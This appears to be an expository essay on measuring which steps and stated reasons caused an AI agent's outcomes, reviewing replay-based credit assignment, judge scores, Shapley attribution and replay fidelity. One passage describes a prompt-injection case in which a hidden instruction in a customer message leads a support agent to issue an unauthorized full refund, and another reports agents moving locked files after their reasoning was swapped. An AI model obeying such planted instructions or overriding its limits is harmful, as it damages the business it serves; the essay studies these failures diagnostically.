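The usual remedy for luck is a longer record. Suppose trades that cite a certain reason win 55 per cent of the time, and the question is whether this differs from 50 per cent. After 100 trades, a worthless reason with a true rate of 50 per cent still has an 18 per cent chance of showing at least 55 wins. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the number of independent trades needed is about

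[(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780.

If the 50 per cent is itself the measured record of another reason, the comparison takes about 1,560 trades for each.

Real trades are not independent, because trades opened on the same day share the same market. Barton and colleagues found that treating DXAP positions as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. If the same factor applied here, the required number of trades would rise from 780 to 780 × 2.5² ≈ 4,900. The whole fleet closed 6,400 positions in about seven weeks, so only a reason that most of the agents cited would have built up enough trades in that time. Markets may also change before a rarer reason has enough trades.

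Small chance variations in timing can easily hide a real difference. In one comparison, two identical agents ran 15 minutes apart, and one lost $88 while the other gained $21. Testing many reasons at once produces more false discoveries. Among 20 worthless reasons, on average one will appear to differ from 50 per cent at this standard.

The win rate can also be the wrong measure. The poker call at the start wins only 42 per cent of the time but is profitable. A reason whose trades win 55 per cent of the time loses money if the average loss is 1.5 times the average gain. In LiveOption's same-day trades, GPT-OSS-120B made money in only 32.4 per cent of sessions, yet its average return was slightly positive before realistic trading costs, because its average gain was 2.2 times its average loss. That result came from a few very good sessions, and an average that depends on so few sessions can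 take even longer to establish than a win rate.

A win rate of 50 per cent is not always the right comparison either. About 78 per cent of the DXAP fleet's trades were bets on rising prices. In a rising market, almost any reason for buying would have a win rate above 50 per cent, even if it had no effect on what the agent bought. A fairer comparison is with trades from the same days, in the same direction and with similar leverage, in which the agent did not have that reason.

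## Household tasks replayed from the middle

The fairest comparison for a trade would be the same day replayed with a different action, which is impossible in a market but possible in a simulated house. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) checks whether common ways of crediting an agent's steps match what those steps changed. It uses ALFWorld, the text simulation of household tasks in which Guo and colleagues tested memories.

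The method, *executed replay*, has four steps:

1. Take a finished run and restore the house to the moment before one of the agent's actions.
2. Have the agent repeat its original action and carry on to the end of the task, 16 times.
3. Do the same with each of four alternatives, which are other actions that the same model proposed at that moment.
4. Compare the success rates.

The effect of the original action at point *t* is

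A(t) = p(original) − ¼ × [p(alternative 1) + … + p(alternative 4)],

where each p is the share of the 16 runs that succeeded. If the original action succeeds in 8 of its 16 runs and the alternatives in 2, 4, 4 and 6, the effect is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The result of the first, recorded run doesn't enter the formula, because that run could have been lucky.

The effect is relative to the alternatives, so if the task needs a mug and all five actions lead to picking it up, the effect is close to zero, even though the agent couldn't succeed without the mug. Some points have no defined effect because the model can't produce four different alternatives. In an earlier round of replays, this happened at 13 per cent of the points, despite up to 300 attempts.

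### Agreement on size but not on order

Zhang picked four points in each of 43 runs by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and replayed all 172 points twice with fresh randomness. That took 27,520 runs. If replay measures the effects well, the two sets should agree. The table compares estimates from the first set, using some or all of its runs, with the full second set:

| Runs per action in the first set | Correlation of sizes | Correlation of ranks | Average difference |
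|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

More runs made the effect sizes agree much better but hardly improved the agreement between rankings. This can happen when a few effects are large and the rest are close to zero. Suppose one set of replays gives five actions effects of 0.60, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and another gives them 0.60, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The correlation of sizes is 0.996 because the large effect is the same in both sets. The correlation of ranks is exactly 0 because the other four actions are in reverse order.

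Each run of the agent has four replayed points and so six pairs of points, which makes 258 pairs. In 108 of them, the two points had equal effects in at least one of the sets. The order was the same in both sets for 103 of the other 150 pairs, or 69 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Replay therefore gives some information about which of two steps mattered more, but not enough to rank steps reliably.

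Few individual effects were clear. In the second set, only 3 of the 172 intervals excluded zero, and the median interval was 0.589 wide. Even if all 80 runs at a point fail, Zhang's method gives each action a possible true success rate of up to 28 per cent, so the effect could be anywhere from −0.28 to +0.28. An estimated effect of zero in these data means that 16 runs per action were too few to detect an effect.

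A nonzero effect can be just as uninformative. The earlier round used three runs per action, or 15 per point, and found nonzero effects at 540 of 1,768 points. But with 15 runs, the effect can be exactly zero only if the total number of successes is a multiple of five. If just one run succeeds, the effect is +0.33 when that run used the original action and −0.08 when it used an alternative. At 509 of the 540 points, the total wasn't a multiple of five, so the effect had to be nonzero. If chance alone had decided which actions got the successes, the expected number of nonzero effects would have been 537, so the count of 540 doesn't show that about a third of the steps mattered.

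### How the usual credit scores compare

Zhang used the earlier round to test two kinds of score that developers use to train agents. In the first, a larger model rated each step as helpful (1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1). The second, *hindsight likelihood*, is the probability that the agent's own model assigns to the action the agent took when given the outcome of the task. The idea is that an action that becomes more probable once the outcome is known probably contributed to it.

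Within each run, Zhang correlated the scores with the replay effects. The judge's median correlation was 0.114 (interval 0.027 to 0.168). Shuffling the scores within runs rarely produced a median that high (p = 0.0024), so the correlation is probably real but weak. It may reflect only the type of action or the stage of the task. The judge did not have the reference answers that the original version of this method provides.

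For hindsight likelihood, the median was 0.019, which is consistent with no alignment. The score depends heavily on how probable the action was to begin with. The difference between an action's score and its replay effect had a median correlation of 0.75 with that probability, so routine actions tended to get more credit than their effects justified.

Noise in the replay effects also limits how well any score can match them. With 16 runs per action, the judge's median correlation was 0.775, but Zhang could calculate it for only 13 of the 43 runs, and its interval starts at zero. The evidence is against trusting these scores for single steps, but it doesn't prove them worthless.

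*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with agents that search a code repository for the files relevant to a problem. The paper credits each step with the change it made in the chance of success, so the credits add up exactly to the outcome minus the chance of success at the start. But after 1,901 replays from 190 points, the effects were still too weak to show which steps had mattered. Judges also placed the blame later in a run when they could see the later steps. An engineer who reads a complete log after a failure sees those steps too, and may make the same mistake.

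### Changing the action and choosing the place

A rough score might still help to repair failed runs. Zhang tested this on the agent's 30 failed runs, using a score to choose one of the four replayed points in each. At that point, Zhang replaced the original action with the alternative that had the most successes in the first set of replays, then used the second set to measure the success rates of both. Separate sets matter because the best of four noisy results is usually partly lucky.

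| Point chosen by | Success with new action | Success with original action | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest hindsight credit | 10.21% | 1.67% | 8.54 |
| Lowest judge score | 10.42% | 5.42% | 5.00 |
| One random choice per run | 6.88% | 3.75% | 3.13 |
| Average over all four points | 7.86% | 4.11% | 3.75 |

The gain of 8.54 points has an interval from 0.6 to 20.6, so changing the action at the points with the lowest hindsight credit probably helped. Comparing new actions at those points with new actions at randomly chosen ones tests whether the score found the agent's mistakes. The difference was 3.33 points (10.21 − 6.88), with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3, so the score may have been no better than chance at choosing where to intervene.

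The 8.54-point gain splits into three parts when the chosen places are compared with the average of all four. New actions at the chosen places did 2.34 points better than new actions at an average place. At an average place, new actions did 3.75 points better than the original ones. The remaining 2.45 points arose because the original actions at the chosen places did worse than average, so any replacement would look better by comparison. Only the 2.34 measures the advantage of the chosen places, and its interval also includes zero.

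Part of the gain may not be repeatable either. In these data, picking the alternative by its measured successes rather than taking the first one listed added 7.5 points. Zhang then used the score to choose from nearly all the moments in the same 30 runs and collected new replays. In those replays, picking by measured successes added only 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 3.8.

Replay can be more useful for training, where errors in single effects can average out over many decisions. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, trained agents that answer questions by searching documents. A small model predicts every decision's credit *d*. With a known probability *q*, the system also replays the decision once with the original action and once with an alternative, which gives a difference in outcome *D*. The credit is then

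d + (D − d) / q if the system replays the decision, and d if it doesn't.

The average of the two cases, weighted by *q* and 1 − *q*, is exactly *D*, so the method is right on average even when the predictions are poor, but a single credit can be far off. With *d* = 0.1, *q* = 0.05 and *D* = 1, the credit can be 0.1 + 0.9 / 0.05 = 18.1, although no decision can change a score between 0 and 1 by more than 1.

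Meng and colleagues checked the method in a small artificial environment where they could calculate every decision's true contribution. The typical error was 0.116 for the predictions alone and 0.067 with replays. The trained agents gave a correct answer with complete evidence 56.7 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 36.8 per cent on another, about four points better than agents trained with the same access to replays but without this correction.

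### The last step that could have saved the run

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers a tool for finding the step that caused a failure. In one example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund did the damage, but the agent had made the decision one step earlier.

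At a given step, the tool can have the agent choose again, force a particular action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the history, or switch to a different model from that step on. To find the cause, it has the agent choose again. This works like resampling a sentence in a trace, except that the agent also carries out its new actions to the end of the task each time.

Resampling a step also reruns everything after it. Resampling the harmless order lookup gives the agent another chance to decide against the refund, so the failure rate falls and the lookup appears to be a cause. Shah therefore looks for the *point of commitment*, the latest step where resampling still has an effect clearly different from zero. In the example, resampling the decision can prevent the refund, but resampling later steps changes little.

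This rule can miss the right step if there are too few runs, because it counts an unclear effect as no effect. If effects are as hard to measure as Zhang's, it will often choose too early a step or none. The rule also picks the last step that could have saved a run, which may not be the step where the run went wrong. If the server agent misreads a log and a later check would catch the error half the time, the rule picks the check as the point of commitment, even though the misreading came first. That is still useful to someone who wants to improve the check.

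For failures that need two mistakes, the tool estimates Shapley values from a sample of orders. Shah tested it on an artificial agent with three steps, whose run fails only if both of two particular steps go wrong. The published figures imply that each of these goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when the agent chooses again. The chance of failure is then 1 if both recorded mistakes stay in place, 0.3 if one does, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if neither does. Each mistake's Shapley value is therefore

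½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455,

and together they account for the whole increase of 0.91. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about 0 for the irrelevant third step. Resampling one step at a time would give 0.91 for the first mistake and 0.7 for the second, far more than the total.

Because the causes are planted, the right answer is known in advance, which is rarely possible with a real agent. But Shah's two test systems are much simpler than a language model with a long history, so they show that the arithmetic works, not how many runs it would take to diagnose a real failure.

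*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that takes less computation. A language model proposes three corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. This repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 per cent, but the system ran the corrected version only for programming problems, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, it relied on a predicted outcome. A correction can also repair a run by supplying something the agent never had, even if the original step was reasonable.

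### Whether the restored copy behaves like the original

All these methods assume that a restored environment behaves as the original would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored byte-for-byte identical copies, and continued each one with a fixed script. Five copies of the same state always behaved identically, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

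The saved files didn't include the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed in the copies than in the original run. When the researchers saved that position too, every difference disappeared. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the fault. Neither would comparing final results, because the script retried each failed call and always reached the same result.

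Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Anyone making such a claim should restore a state from the middle of the run, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. They should also publish a *replay certificate*, the measured rate at which the restored state agrees with the original run when nothing is changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Causal Agent Replay comes closest to this standard but doesn't report that rate.

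The right certificate depends on the claim. Comparing two individual runs requires the same random events in both. Estimating average effects, such as Zhang's and Shah's, requires only the same probabilities, so the sequence of tool failures can differ as long as failures are equally common. Exact agreement may be impossible for company-hosted models. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent such a model identical requests with the same random seed, none of the four responses they could compare matched the original.

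### From the action back to the reason

Executed replay credits actions. In the server example, it can estimate *u* − *w*, the effect of a rollback on the chance of recovery. A stated reason can share that credit only if it changed what the agent did.

Written reasoning sometimes changes an agent's actions. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes agents that had to move files without touching any that were locked. With their own reasoning, two Qwen models never moved the locked file. When the experimenters substituted reasoning from a version of the task in which the file was unlocked, the models moved it in 43 of 114 cases and 41 of 104. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that swapped reasoning had a similar influence, which weakened as the model came to favour a particular action more strongly.

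Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, went further and followed the changed actions to the end of the task. They replaced the written reasoning of a model that controls a simulated robot arm, for example by changing "grasp" to "release". The gripper's commands then differed from the original run in 19 to 27 per cent of the edited segments, but the arm still completed 87 to 91 per cent of its tasks, compared with 86 per cent with the original reasoning. It completed 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with no reasoning at all. With 100 tasks per condition, the study could have missed an effect of up to about ten percentage points.

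By contrast, steering a driving model's reasoning towards correct descriptions of the road reduced its collision rate from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent on 300 difficult simulated drives. The experiment didn't measure how much each reason contributed to the improvement.

To measure both links for reason A, an engineer would need a copy of the shop's servers that can return to the moment before the agent writes A. The experiment would have three parts:

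1. Sample many decisions with A in the trace, and many in which resampling has kept A out. The shares that are rollbacks give *p* and *p′*.
2. Force a rollback in some runs and one of the agent's other usual responses in the rest, then run each to the end. The recovery rates give *u* and *w*.
3. Run the agent to the end without forcing anything, with and without A. The difference in recovery is A's total effect, including any effect through later decisions.

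With the starting values (0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3), A's effect is 0.2. Measuring it to within 0.05 using the third part alone would take about 670 complete runs with A and 670 without. Using the first two parts would take about 105 complete runs with a rollback and 105 without, plus 1,000 sampled decisions in each condition. The sampled decisions add little work because they stop before the agent touches the servers.

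That saving depends on the assumption that A affects recovery only through this one decision. If the engineer drops the assumption and measures *u* and *w* separately with and without A, the total rises to more than 1,200 complete runs. The engineer can use the third part to test the assumption, but a precise test takes as many runs as measuring the effect directly.

The 1,340 runs for one reason in one incident would take about 1.4 hours on one high-end graphics processor at the speed of Zhang's replays, and about nine hours at the speed of He and colleagues'. Measuring an effect of 0.02 with the same relative precision would take roughly 100 times as many runs.

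Side effects may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Shah excludes real tools that have them, because a replay can't reverse a refund or unsend an email. The engineer would have to work on a copy of the shop with simulated customers, and would need evidence that a rollback fixes the copy about as often as it fixes the real servers.
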